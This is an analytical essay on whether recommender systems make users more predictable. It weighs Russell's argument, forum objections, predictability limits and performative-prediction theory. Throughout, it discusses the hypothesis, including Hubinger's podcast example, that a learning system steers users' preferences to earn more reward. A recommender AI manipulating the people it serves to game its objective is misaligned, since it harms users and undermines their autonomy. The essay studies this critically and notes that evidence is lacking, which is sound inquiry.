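# Do learning systems make their users easier to predict? The reasoning and the evidence

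## The claim that algorithms make people predictable

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a person sees, usually by predicting how that person will respond to each one. Recommenders order the posts on social media, choose the next video on YouTube and pick the products at the top of an online shop. In *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on keeping artificial intelligence under human control, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that an algorithm that maximises clicks does best by changing its users as well as serving them: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He was rejecting the usual account, in which a person's tastes are fixed and the software gets better at matching them as it gathers data.

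Russell reasons that a platform earns more from predictable users because it can show them items they will probably click. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click, a claim that experiments on feeds can test. The algorithm therefore learns, he argues, to modify its environment, which is the user's mind. Murray's *Algorithms That Change Us* reprints the passage, in which Russell says the algorithms are not particularly intelligent but are powerful because they directly influence billions of people. He lists the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences.

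Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) questioned those political consequences early, citing studies in which YouTube's algorithm did not tend to radicalise viewers and perhaps did the reverse. The reviewer had heard people say, though, that older versions of the algorithm were much worse. Such studies concern extremism and leave open whether a feed makes people easier to predict, which could happen to a fan of cookery videos as well as to a partisan.

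By 2022 Russell had changed his wording and said more about his evidence. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he said that the way to maximise clicks is to send people a chain of content that makes them more susceptible to whatever comes next, and that the algorithms have learned to do this, "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built". Asked whether algorithms are destroying society, he answered that we do not know, because the social media companies keep the data to themselves. The support he offers is therefore theoretical. In his account, one nudge does little, but hundreds a day, for days on end, can move a person a long way.

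### Terms

A simple recommender estimates how likely each person is to click each candidate item, then shows them the items with the highest estimates. The click rate is the share of displayed items that people click. Many platforms also count viewing time, which Russell treats as nearly the same target.

Engineers can train such a system in several ways. Supervised learning fits a model to past examples with known answers, such as a log of which displayed items were clicked. A bandit algorithm picks an item, records the immediate result, and balances trying unfamiliar items against repeating those that have done well. Reinforcement learning, in the form relevant here, trains a system on the rewards from a whole sequence of actions, so it can learn to show an item that gets fewer clicks today but leads to more next week.

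We also need to distinguish changes in users' behaviour, beliefs and preferences. Behaviour is what people do, such as clicking, scrolling past, buying or leaving. Beliefs are what they take to be true. Preferences are what they want, and Russell uses the word as economists do, to mean a person's ranking of all possible futures. People may not know their own ranking. Russell told the World Economic Forum that he had never tasted durian and so could not say whether he would prefer a future with durian.

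A shopper might read a review praising a feature she had never considered, and then buy a different model. Her behaviour changed because her beliefs did, though her preferences may have stayed the same. According to Fortune (2021), getting this kind of information at the moment of choice makes consumers harder to predict, and product recommendations are one source of it. A recommender can therefore make its users less predictable as well as more predictable.

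The platform observes only behaviour. Russell also treats behaviour as evidence in his proposals for safe AI, where one of his three principles is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences (Quanta Magazine, 2020). Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, think that platforms go wrong when they infer what users want from what users do, because many users seem to regret the time they spend. If a person's clicks grow narrower over a year, the platform cannot tell from the log alone whether her wants narrowed, her beliefs changed or she formed a habit.

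### The argument in five premises

Russell states his argument in a paragraph and leaves several steps implicit. The full argument has five premises, and each needs a different kind of support.

1. The system's reward is engagement, such as clicks or viewing time, or else accurate prediction. Company documents and engineering papers can establish this.
2. Predictable users yield more of that reward. Support would come from comparing users who differ in predictability but have the same general appetite for clicking.
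3. The items on the screen change what people later do, believe or want. This takes experiments that vary what people see and afterwards measure everyone under equal conditions, away from their personal feeds.
4. Training lets the system learn from that change. To judge this, one has to know which results the training counts, and how long after an item appears it goes on counting them.
5. The gain is large enough for training to find amid noise. Here only sizes will do: the effect of changing people, set against the gain from ordinary matching and the random variation in clicks.

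If all five hold, training will favour recommenders that push people towards predictability, even if no engineer intended this. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's account of Russell's views, the effect is a by-product of how people design the algorithms, and the money an algorithm earns makes it hard for researchers to change it afterwards.

The premise about predictable users is not obvious, because a user can be easy to predict and still rarely click. If someone clicks one item in a hundred, guessing "no click" every time is right 99% of the time. Someone who clicks half of all items gives the platform fifty times as many clicks, but each one is as hard to predict as a coin toss. The second person is more susceptible but less predictable. Russell's claim in the book is about predictability and his claim in the interview is about susceptibility, so evidence for one may not support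 the other.

The claim that people can change under outside influence is easier to support. Franklin (2022), in slides for a workshop on AI safety, cites a 2012 experiment by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, who secretly altered the preferences that participants had given. Participants often changed their views to match the false record, which makes it plausible that stated views are pliable. But the experiment did not involve a recommender, and the experimenters chose the direction of the change, so it does not show whether a feed makes people more predictable.

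### Groff's objection from size

In an April 2021 forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021), Zach Groff asked for the evidence behind Russell's passage. He granted that a sophisticated enough system would in principle do what Russell describes, but he was surprised by the claim that it was already happening. He thought that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would be lost in the noise and would be small compared with the gain from showing people what they already like.

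A small calculation helps to separate the two halves of this. Suppose that a recommender can show item A, the best match for a person's present tastes, or item B, which draws a click less often but leaves the person slightly more likely to click on everything afterwards. Let c be the click probability that the system gives up by showing B, d the rise in click probability on each later item, and N the number of later items over which the rise lasts. Item B pays only if

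N × d > c.

If c is 0.02 and d is 0.001 (figures invented for illustration), the change has to last for more than 20 items, which a keen user may see in one sitting. So a tiny effect can produce a net gain if it persists.

At a click rate of 10 per cent, detecting a rise of 0.001 at two standard errors takes about 720,000 displayed items in each of two comparison groups, and more in practice, because clicks by the same person are not independent. No single user supplies that much data, so noise prevents a system from learning such an effect from one person's record. A large platform does have enough data, since Russell puts the traffic on social media at trillions of events a week. Its system could therefore learn the effect from all users' records combined, provided that the training method credits the later clicks to the earlier item.

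Groff's comparison with ordinary matching is harder to answer. He wrote further down the thread that changing somebody's outlook takes prolonged exposure, which means many separate recommendations that the person accepts. He argued that the direct reward from those clicks must be far larger than the reward from any later change in the person. If he is right, a recommender that ignores the future would build almost the same feed as one that plans for it, so the feed would not be evidence of planning. His argument is weak only where the items that change people differ from the items they most want to click.

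Groff also distinguished between gaining new information and changing what one wants. Someone who is shown an unfamiliar YouTube channel may click on its follow-up videos for months. She has become more predictable, so an algorithm has an incentive to introduce her to such channels, but she may want nothing that she did not want before. It seemed to Groff that Russell was making a stronger claim, that people's wants change even when their information stays the same. Ozzie Gooen replied that the two are hard to separate, and asked whether groups that divide over abortion differ in their preferences or in their information.

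This distinction hardly matters to the platform, which earns the same from either kind of click, but it matters a good deal for Russell's wording. The channel example shows that a feed can make behaviour more predictable, but it doesn't show that a feed changes preferences.

Groff sketched an experiment in which one group uses a recommender and a second does not. Both groups are then put in the same environment to see whether the first has become easier to predict. He suspected the experiment would show no difference, and admitted that it would not separate information from preferences.

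### By-product or purpose

Within an hour of Groff's post, a commenter called reallyeli suggested a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them. He later added that the content makes people more extreme, which leads them to click on more of it. This explanation does not depend on any gain from predictability. Groff replied that he also favoured it and could not work out why Russell thought it was wrong.

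The same difference arises outside politics. A system that optimises for predictability selects items for their effect on a person's later choices, whereas one that only gets better at forecasting may settle on a narrow range of things to advertise, and people's tastes may drift towards that range as a by-product. Franklin's slides describe something close to the second case, in which narrow recommendations make users more predictable, often without anybody intending it, and the system's owners still benefit. A benefit to the owners is therefore compatible with either explanation.

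Another commenter, SamClarke, thought the algorithm's intentions were irrelevant. If changing users is a good way to score well in training, then training will produce an algorithm that does it. In reply, reallyeli stopped talking about intentions and asked whether training would select a model that showed less extreme content if such content did not make people's views more predictable. He guessed that it would select the same model, because extreme content gets clicks in the short term anyway.

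This was only a guess, but the question is a better test than any count of radicalised users, and it comes close to what "deliberate" would have to mean for software. He also proposed testing it by offering the algorithm two items, one with a high chance of a click and another with a lower chance that polarises the people who do click. If the algorithm chose the second, short-term clicks would be hard to accept as the explanation. He did not know whether such an item occurs naturally.

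### What Hubinger said

Evan Hubinger made a narrower claim than Russell's on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, though readers have also taken his remark for a statement of Russell's claim. Hubinger was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. According to the transcript, the host, Daniel Filan, asked how a model could come to care about results beyond the part of training it is rewarded for. Hubinger gave the example of a YouTube recommender that keeps learning from new data while in use. He said it might show people videos that change their views, so that those views become easier to satisfy later.

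Hubinger spoke of people who are easier to satisfy, which is different from being easier to predict. Someone who enjoys almost anything is easy to satisfy. A collector who will look at only one rare model of watch is perfectly predictable, but a recommender with no such watches to show will never please him. Hubinger was also describing what training "could" reward. He said this kind of behaviour "actually can happen a lot" and pointed to work by David Krueger and others on systems whose outputs alter the data they later receive, but he named no deployed recommender that had done it.

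His more specific example was population-based training, in which engineers run many versions of a model side by side, adjust them, and keep those with the best results over many rounds. If one version happens to make people easier to satisfy in the next round, it scores better and the engineers keep it, even when each version learns only from immediate results. This gives the premise about training a concrete mechanism, but it applies to a real feed only if the company running it selects its models in a similar way, over a period long enough for the change in people to affect the scores.

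## Why a predictable user can be worth more

Russell's argument holds only if predictable users yield more reward than unpredictable ones, which depends on what the system has to predict. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (Xu, Ding and Li, 2026) defines predictability as the best expected accuracy any algorithm could achieve on a given task with given data. Suppose that, given everything a platform knows about a viewer, her next video will be about cookery with probability 0.6, football with probability 0.3 and politics with probability 0.1. The most accurate rule is to guess cookery every time, so her predictability is 0.6.

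More elaborate rules do worse. A system that guessed cookery 60% of the time, football 30% and politics 10% would be right only 46% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025), a review with the same lead author, gives the general proof. Whatever mixture of guesses an algorithm makes, its accuracy is a weighted average of the true probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A person's overall predictability is that largest probability, averaged over all the histories she might have.

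How predictable a person is depends on the task as well as the person. The review describes work on web browsing by Kulshrestha and colleagues, who estimated the limit of predictability at 80 to 90% for naming the site where a person spent longest in each stretch of time, but 60 to 80% for naming the next site visited. The task also matters for physical movement. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) puts the limit at about 71% for predicting where people move next, compared with more than 90% in earlier work that also gave credit for predicting that they would stay put.

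Predictability can also change with circumstances. In a study of bank customers that the review covers, forecasts became less accurate during the COVID-19 pandemic. Accuracy soon recovered for the most predictable customers, but forecasts for the least predictable stayed unstable.

### The error that better modelling removes

Recommenders usually output a probability for each item, so we need a measure of error for probabilities. Let Y be 1 if the person clicks an item and 0 if she does not. Let p be the true probability of a click given the information available, and q the model's forecast. The expected squared error is

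E[(Y − q)²] = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

To derive this, we can write Y − q as (Y − p) + (p − q) and square it. The cross term averages to zero because Y − p does. The expected squared error is therefore the variance of the click, p(1 − p), plus the square of the model's error, (p − q)². If p is 0.3 and the model forecasts 0.5, this is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25. A perfect model would still have an expected squared error of 0.21.

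Many systems train on log loss instead, which penalises a model by −log₂ of the probability it gave to whatever happened. The expected log loss splits in a similar way:

expected log loss = H(p) + D(p‖q).

Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of the click, which measures how uncertain the click is. D(p‖q) is the divergence, which measures how far the forecast q is from the true probability p. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. In the same example, the loss is 1 bit, of which 0.88 is entropy and 0.12 is divergence.

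Improving the model moves its prediction q closer to the person's actual click probability p, so it can reduce only the squared gap or the divergence. The variance or the entropy falls only if p itself changes. For example, if the person came to click this item 10% of the time instead of 30%, the lowest expected squared error any model could achieve would fall from 0.21 to 0.09.

However, p depends on the information available to the system. Suppose the person clicks 60% of the time in the evening and never in the morning, and the system shows her the item equally often in each. If the system has no data on the time of day, p is 0.3 and the variance is 0.21. If it has that data, the variance is 0.24 in the evening and zero in the morning, or 0.12 on average. So "irreducible" error is irreducible only for a given set of information, and a platform can reduce it by collecting more data about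 people as well as by changing them.

### Entropy and the ceiling on accuracy

Entropy in bits is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify an outcome. A 50/50 choice has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90/10 choice has about 0.47. Eight equally likely items have 3 bits, since three questions that each halve the list will identify the item. Xu and colleagues (2026) give the exact result that no code that unambiguously identifies the next item can use fewer bits on average than the entropy, and that the best code uses less than one bit more.

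Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, turns entropy into a ceiling on accuracy. Take a person's likeliest item, with probability Π, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other N − 1 items. No other way of spreading it has as much entropy. A person whose choices have entropy S therefore cannot be more predictable than the value of Π that solves

S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1).

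With two items and an entropy of 0.47 bits, the method gives exactly the right answer, 0.9. Song and colleagues introduced it in 2010. Using phone records from 45,000 people, they estimated that a person's location could be predicted at most 93% of the time.

The equation works badly for recommenders because N is so large. Someone who picks at random among eight favourite songs has an entropy of 3 bits, and no algorithm can name her next song more than 12.5% of the time. If we enter N = 8, the equation gives the correct 12.5%, but with a catalogue of a thousand songs it gives 78%, and with a million it gives 88%, even though she never plays the extra songs. When Xu and colleagues held the true limit constant in artificial data and enlarged the catalogue, the Fano estimates rose in the same way. The 2025 review reports that highly random sequences often received ceilings above 50%. In mobility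 research, counting only the places a person could reach next lowered the 93% figure to between 81 and 85%, according to *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016).

Feeds also show several items at once. The usual adjustment for this subtracts the number of guesses from the size of the catalogue. *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) points out that this hardly changes the result when the catalogue is large, so the ceiling for ten guesses is almost the same as for one. But a screen that lists all eight of our listener's favourites will always include her next song.

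The entropy estimate that goes into the equation can also be wrong. Researchers usually base it on how well a person's record compresses. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) shows that this estimate converges slowly and tends to be too high for short records, which sets the ceiling too low. In *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018), neural networks predicted movements more accurately than the supposed maximum. *On Predictability of Time Series* (2018) adds that the original method mixes logarithm bases. An entropy of 1 bit is 0.69 in natural units, so entering the natural figure into a base-2 equation makes people look more predictable than they are.

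These faults matter for testing Russell's claim. The compression estimate of a user's entropy tends to fall as her record grows, and the Fano ceiling rises as a platform adds items. Either effect would make an unchanged person appear to grow more predictable over the years.

Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a measure that does not need N. They prove that the best possible accuracy on the next item is at least 2 to the power −S, with S in bits. For the eight songs this gives exactly the right answer, 12.5%. For a 90/10 choice it gives 72%, well below the true 90%, so it is a cautious lower bound and does not provide an upper one. Ranking eleven public data sets by this measure gave nearly the same order of difficulty as ranking them by the best results from 18 recommenders (a rank correlation of 0.914, against 0.864 for the Fano estimate).

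Those results also show how far the recommenders were from perfect prediction. On a set of a million film ratings, the best one correctly predicted the next film 7% of the time with one guess and 39% with twenty. On one set of exercises from an educational program, it predicted the next exercise 45% of the time with one guess. We can't tell how much of the remaining error a better model could remove.

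### Accuracy and clicks

The rare clicker in the earlier example was easy to predict but brought in few clicks, and someone who never clicks brings in none. Variance and entropy do not reflect this, because both stay the same if the probabilities of clicking and not clicking are swapped. Someone who clicks 5% of items and someone who clicks 95% have the same variance (0.0475) and the same entropy (0.29 bits), though the second clicks nineteen times as often.

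A click-maximiser therefore benefits from better predictions of which item a person would click, because these change what it shows. Greater certainty about whether the person will click does not help it. Some of the regularity in people's online behaviour is no help in choosing items either. Schnauber-Stockmann and colleagues, whose work the 2025 review also describes, found that digital activity is predictable mainly because people start at fixed times, and much less because of the paths they take once online.

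The most direct evidence on value comes from online shopping. Xu and colleagues report in the review that Yeo and colleagues scored customers by predictability and found that high scorers bought significantly more often when they saw personalised recommendations. A model of the whole market worked better for customers with low scores. This fits Russell's premise, but the score combined how stable a customer's behaviour was with how much she interacted with the shop. Keen shoppers therefore scored higher, and they may buy more anyway. The finding doesn't show that the same customer would buy more if her behaviour became more stable.

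Regularity and activity are hard to separate in other data too. In the 2026 paper, users with more recorded interactions were more predictable, partly because long histories make stable tastes easier to detect. *Empirical Analysis of the Online Rating Systems* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) found that on Amazon and on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the entropy of choices was higher for moderately active users than for the least active, then fell steadily as activity rose further. But the study measured entropy over the popularity of the chosen items, which is a poor stand-in for taste. It also compared users with different levels of activity instead of following the same people over time.

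### A user with two moods

A small example shows how regularity can be worth something when a person's appetite stays the same. In each session, a user wants either A or B, with equal chance. If the recommender shows her what she wants, she clicks 40% of the time, and otherwise she clicks 10% of the time. (All the figures are invented.)

A recommender that cannot detect her mood matches it half the time and gets 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25 clicks per item. One that detects her mood perfectly gets 0.40. A settled user wants A in 90% of sessions, so a recommender that always shows her A gets 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.37 without detecting her mood.

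| Case | Clicks per item | Uncertainty about the mood (bits) | Uncertainty about the click (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed user, mood unknown | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Mixed user, mood sensed | 0.40 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Settled user, always shown A | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.95 |

Sensing the mood adds 0.15 clicks per item, and having a settled user adds 0.12, or 80% as much. Settled and mixed users both click 40% of the items that match what they want, so the gain from a settled user comes entirely from more frequent matches. The example leaves out what the system would lose while turning a mixed user into a settled one, which only a system that plans over many sessions could take into account.

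The last column of the table shows that the settled user's clicks are harder to predict than the mixed user's, even though her mood is easier to predict, because a click rate of 37% is closer to a coin toss than one of 25%. A system that was rewarded for accurate click forecasts, and could detect her mood, would do best by showing her what she did not want. Her click rate would then be 10%, with an entropy of only 0.47 bits. Russell's account allows the reward to be either engagement or accurate prediction, and in this example the two rewards lead to opposite feeds.

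A settled user also adds less as the recommender gets better at sensing mood. If it can guess the mixed user's mood correctly 80% of the time, it already earns 0.34, so a settled user adds only 0.03. If it always guesses correctly, a settled user adds nothing, because both users yield 0.40. Platforms that know a lot about what people want at the moment have less to gain from steady wants than platforms that know little.

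### What else makes regular users cheaper

The two-mood example assumes that the platform has equally good material for both moods. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) observe in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some preferences are easier to satisfy because more content exists for them. Suppose the platform has so little good B material that even a user in the mood for B clicks it only 20% of the time. If the platform senses the mixed user's mood perfectly, its click rate is now 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.30, while the settled user still yields 0.37 with no sensing. When the material is this uneven, a user who wants what the platform has is worth more to it than one who often wants something else, even if it always knows the second user's mood.

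Carroll, Russell and colleagues also suggest that a strong preference for one type of content may bring more engagement than a neutral one. If the mixed user became keener and clicked 50% of what she wanted, blind serving would yield 0.30 instead of 0.25, even though her moods would be as hard to guess as before. An enthusiast may therefore be worth more because she is keen rather than because she is predictable. They add that nobody had yet measured the extent of harmful influence on preferences in practice.

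Predictable users also reduce the work of modelling. If most people on a platform fall into a few stable types, the system has fewer patterns to learn and can identify a newcomer's type after fewer trial items. There is some evidence that predictable users' records are also more useful for training. Xu and colleagues kept the test users and the amount of added training data the same, and varied only whose records they added. Recommendations for the test users improved most with records from highly predictable users, less with records from random users, and least with records from unpredictable users. The advantage was largest when they added only a little data, so a platform with billions of records may gain much less.

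The same paper found that people who mostly chose popular items were more predictable than people who sought out obscure ones. A popular item has a long record of who liked it, so a recommender can accurately predict who else will like it, while an obscure item may have only a few clicks.

### Boredom, departure and new interests

A settled user may get bored, however, which could offset these savings. The figure of 0.37 assumes that she keeps clicking 40% of the A items she wants to see, however many she has already seen. If repetition lowers that rate below about 27%, she is worth less than the mixed user served blind. Her click rate will probably fall less for a subject with a constant supply of new material, such as football, than for one in which every item resembles the last.

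The settled user may also leave sooner. Suppose the mixed user has a 5% chance of abandoning the platform after each session, so she stays for 20 sessions on average. If the settled user's chance is 7.4%, she stays for only 13.5 sessions on average, which cancels out her extra clicks per session. This difference of 2.4 percentage points would be hard to notice in one person's record. A system that counts only immediate clicks would miss the loss and overvalue settled users.

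Showing a user a narrow range of items also hides interests that neither she nor the platform knows about. If she would click on 60% of items about some untried subject C, finding it would raise her clicks per item from 0.37 to 0.60, a gain nearly twice what the platform got when she settled. But experimenting loses more clicks once she has settled. With the mixed user, A and B do equally well, so showing B instead of A loses nothing. With the settled user, each B item earns 0.13 clicks where an A item would have earned 0.37. A system that avoids this loss will be slow to notice when her tastes change.

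Whether predictable users are worth more therefore depends largely on what the platform counts as reward. If it rewards accurate forecasts, they are worth more almost by definition, but the ideal user is then one who never clicks, since her behavior is the easiest to forecast. If it rewards clicks, Russell's premise holds when two conditions are met. The first is that a person becomes more regular in *which* items she wants, without clicking them less or leaving sooner. The second is that the platform either cannot detect what she wants from moment to moment or has much better material for some of her wants than for others.

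## Two ways to predict well: learning and steering

The formula for squared error in the previous section treats a person's click probability p as fixed, whatever the forecast q is. But a recommender uses its forecasts to choose what to show her. If the software predicts that she will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes her more likely to click it. Computer scientists call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts.

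*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, starts with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory. In 1928 he argued that theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because when a forecaster has authority and a wide audience, people act on the forecast and change the result. He thought this affected all predictions about society, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather.

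### When a public forecast comes true

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in a separate paper, replied in 1954 by asking whether a forecaster could allow for the public's reaction and publish a number that would still turn out right. Let ŷ be the published forecast and R(ŷ) the outcome that follows, both between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ.

Simon studied elections, where voters may rally to the candidate who is ahead. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a candidate would get 30% of the vote if the forecast were 0%, and gains half a point for every point in the forecast, so R(ŷ) = 0.3 + 0.5ŷ. A forecast of 50% would be wrong because it would produce a result of 55%, but a forecast of 60% would be exactly right.

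Such a forecast exists whenever R is continuous, meaning a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. On a graph, R starts at or above the diagonal line R(ŷ) = ŷ and ends at or below it, so it must meet the line. If R can jump, there may be no such forecast. For example, if the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below a half and 0 otherwise, every forecast is wrong.

In this setting, a forecast that comes true has no error, so no other forecast could do better. When outcomes are partly random, a forecast can be right on average and still have a large error, and a different forecast may do better.

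### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. They describe a model by its settings, θ, and introduce a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results when people live with that model. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

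PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A model is optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is stable if no other model would have a lower error on the data that result from using it. Engineers can check for stability by collecting data, fitting a new model and seeing whether it does better. They cannot check for optimality this way, because they cannot observe how people would have responded to a model they never used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data never give engineers a reason to replace the model, even if a better one exists.

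Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, which we can replace with a click. Suppose there are two types of people. When the system forecasts a 50% chance of a click for everyone, the first type clicks 70% of the time and the second type 30%. Each type's click rate also moves in the same direction as its forecast. For every 10 points the first type's forecast rises above 50%, their click rate rises by 2 points, and for every 10 points the second type's forecast falls below 50%, their click rate falls by 2 points.

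A model trained on the original data forecasts 70% for the first type, who then click 74% of the time. Retraining raises the forecast to 74%, and the click rate rises to 74.8%. Repeated retraining settles at 75%, where the forecast matches the click rate. But forecasting 83.3% gives the lowest error, even though people then click only 76.7% of the time.

| Forecast for the first type | Actual click rate | Expected squared error |
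|---|---|---|
| 70%, on the original data | 70% | 0.2100 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 83.3% (optimal) | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

Exaggerating the forecast lowers the overall error because it makes people more extreme, and so more predictable, by enough to outweigh the error that the exaggeration adds. This is close to what Russell describes. However, most of the fall in error comes from ordinary retraining, which does not account for its effect on people, so a platform could see its users become more predictable without ever finding the optimal model. The example also assumes that people move towards the forecast, which Russell's critics would want to see shown.

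### The learning term and the steering term

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of reducing error with an identity. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a model that might replace it. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the new model's error on data collected under the old one, and they call reducing it learning. The bracketed term is the change in the new model's error once people respond to that model, and they call reducing this term steering.

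The steering term can be negative even if nobody tried to make it so. In the click example, the model that forecasts 70% has an error of 0.21 on the original data and 0.194 once it is in use, so its steering term is −0.016, even though it was trained without taking people's response into account. A negative steering term would therefore not show that a system had learned to steer.

### What retraining finds

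Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining. In the theory, this means repeatedly fitting the best model to the data that the last model produced. Perdomo and colleagues use three quantities to prove when this process converges.

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how much people respond. If the model's settings change by one unit, the data shift by at most ε. (The measure of the shift is the earth mover's distance, the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other.)
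- The strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature of the error as the settings change. A large γ means that the error forms a steep-sided bowl with a clear lowest point.
- The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of that bowl can change when the data shift by one unit.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by εβ/γ or less.

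To see why, suppose the last round of retraining changed the settings by one unit. The data then shift by at most ε, which tilts the bowl by at most εβ. Because the bowl's curvature is at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is less than one, each adjustment leads to a smaller one. With a ratio of 0.5, less than a thousandth of the original distance remains after ten rounds. In the click example, each correction is a fifth of the one before (4 points, then 0.8).

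Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues construct an error measure with no curvature for which the model alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly people respond. In the earlier example of a jump, retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1. Always forecasting 0.5 gives the lowest squared error in that example, although every forecast is off by 0.5.

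The theorem extends to systems that update after every data point, which is closer to how a feed might learn. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the same threshold applies if the updates shrink at a suitable rate. Neural networks are harder to cover because their error, plotted against their settings, generally doesn't form the single bowl that the theorem requires. The survey describes work by Mofakhami and colleagues that relaxes this requirement by measuring how people respond to changes in the predictions rather than in the settings.

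Where people barely respond to a model, a stable model is nearly optimal. Perdomo and colleagues show that the settings of a stable model and an optimal one differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the error can change with the data. But retraining can also converge to the model with the highest performative risk of all, as it does in an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) for any ε between γ/2β and γ/β.

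### A wrong forecast that calms the outcome

A simpler example isolates the kind of steering that Russell has in mind. Let the system forecast a number θ between 0 and 1. Whatever it forecasts, the outcome averages 0, but the variance of the outcome is 1 − θ, so higher forecasts make people steadier. The expected squared error is again the variance plus the square of the miss:

PR(θ) = θ² + 1 − θ.

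Retraining fits the average of the data, which is always 0, so it chooses θ = 0 in the first round and stays there, with an error of 1. The error formula is lowest where its slope, 2θ − 1, is zero, which gives θ = 0.5 and an error of 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. A forecast deliberately set away from the average does better because it makes the outcome vary less.

| Forecast | Error on data gathered under a forecast of 0 | Error once the forecast is in use |
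|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.06 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 1.56 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The best forecast does 0.25 worse than a forecast of 0 on the old data, but 0.25 better in use. In the identity, its learning term is 1.25 and its steering term is −0.5. Retraining minimises only the learning term, so it ends at one of the two worst forecasts in the last column.

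It would also undo the better forecast, 0.5, if engineers happened to start from it. With 0.5 in use, the data have an average of 0 and a variance of 0.5, so switching to a forecast of 0 seems to cut the error from 0.75 to 0.5. After the switch, the variance returns to 1 and the error rises to 1.

To find the better forecast, somebody has to put different forecasts into use and compare their errors, or model how people respond. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, mention randomised experiments and A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of its product to different groups of users. Old records are less useful, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that an analyst can recover the effect of past forecasts in some cases, such as when the old system included suitable randomness. If each forecast was a smooth and exact function of a person's characteristics,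 recovery is not guaranteed, because the effect of the forecast may be impossible to separate from the effect of those characteristics.

The gain depends heavily on the strength of the influence. If the variance is 1 − kθ, where k measures how strongly the forecast calms people, the best forecast is k/2 and the gain over retraining is k²/4. Reducing k from 1 to 0.1 therefore cuts the gain by a factor of a hundred, from 0.25 to 0.0025. Groff's objection from size is thus strongest where influence is weak.

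### Performative power

Hardt and colleagues define a measure of a whole firm's influence, which they call performative power, or P. For each change the firm could make to its algorithm, they take the average distance between people's data as they are and as they would be after the change. P is the largest of these averages. An investigator studying radical videos, for example, could measure distance as the change in hours that a person spends watching them.

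If P is small, no available model can move people far, so the data under any model resemble the data the firm already has, and the steering term is close to zero. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model trained on existing data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the optimum, where L is again the rate at which error changes with the data. With L at 1 and P at 0.01, steering could reduce the error by at most 0.04. This is only an upper limit, so a firm that can move people far may still gain nothing from doing so.

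They also state Russell's idea in general terms, saying that a platform can steer people towards kinds of consumption and production that are "easier to predict and monetize". Their examples include rewarding video makers for consistency, so that each channel's audience becomes more predictable, and recommending addictive videos. They describe what a firm might do and do not report that any platform has done it.

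The paper's model of a market suggests when a firm will have this power. In the model, people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision from an algorithm, much as video makers adjust their videos to rank higher. They will do this as long as the service still leaves them better off than their alternatives would. A monopoly can therefore have a lot of power, and it has most when it can tailor decisions to each person. Two firms that offer identical services have none in equilibrium. But the model assumes that people know the algorithm and respond rationally, which fits a video maker chasing views better than a viewer whose tastes drift.

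Hardt and colleagues also consider many firms that share the same users equally. Each firm has little power, and as the number of firms grows, their models approach a stable point, as if each firm were only retraining. If the firms colluded, they would choose the model that is optimal for a monopoly. So competition can remove each firm's reason to steer, even though people still change in response to all the firms together.

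### Measuring power in search

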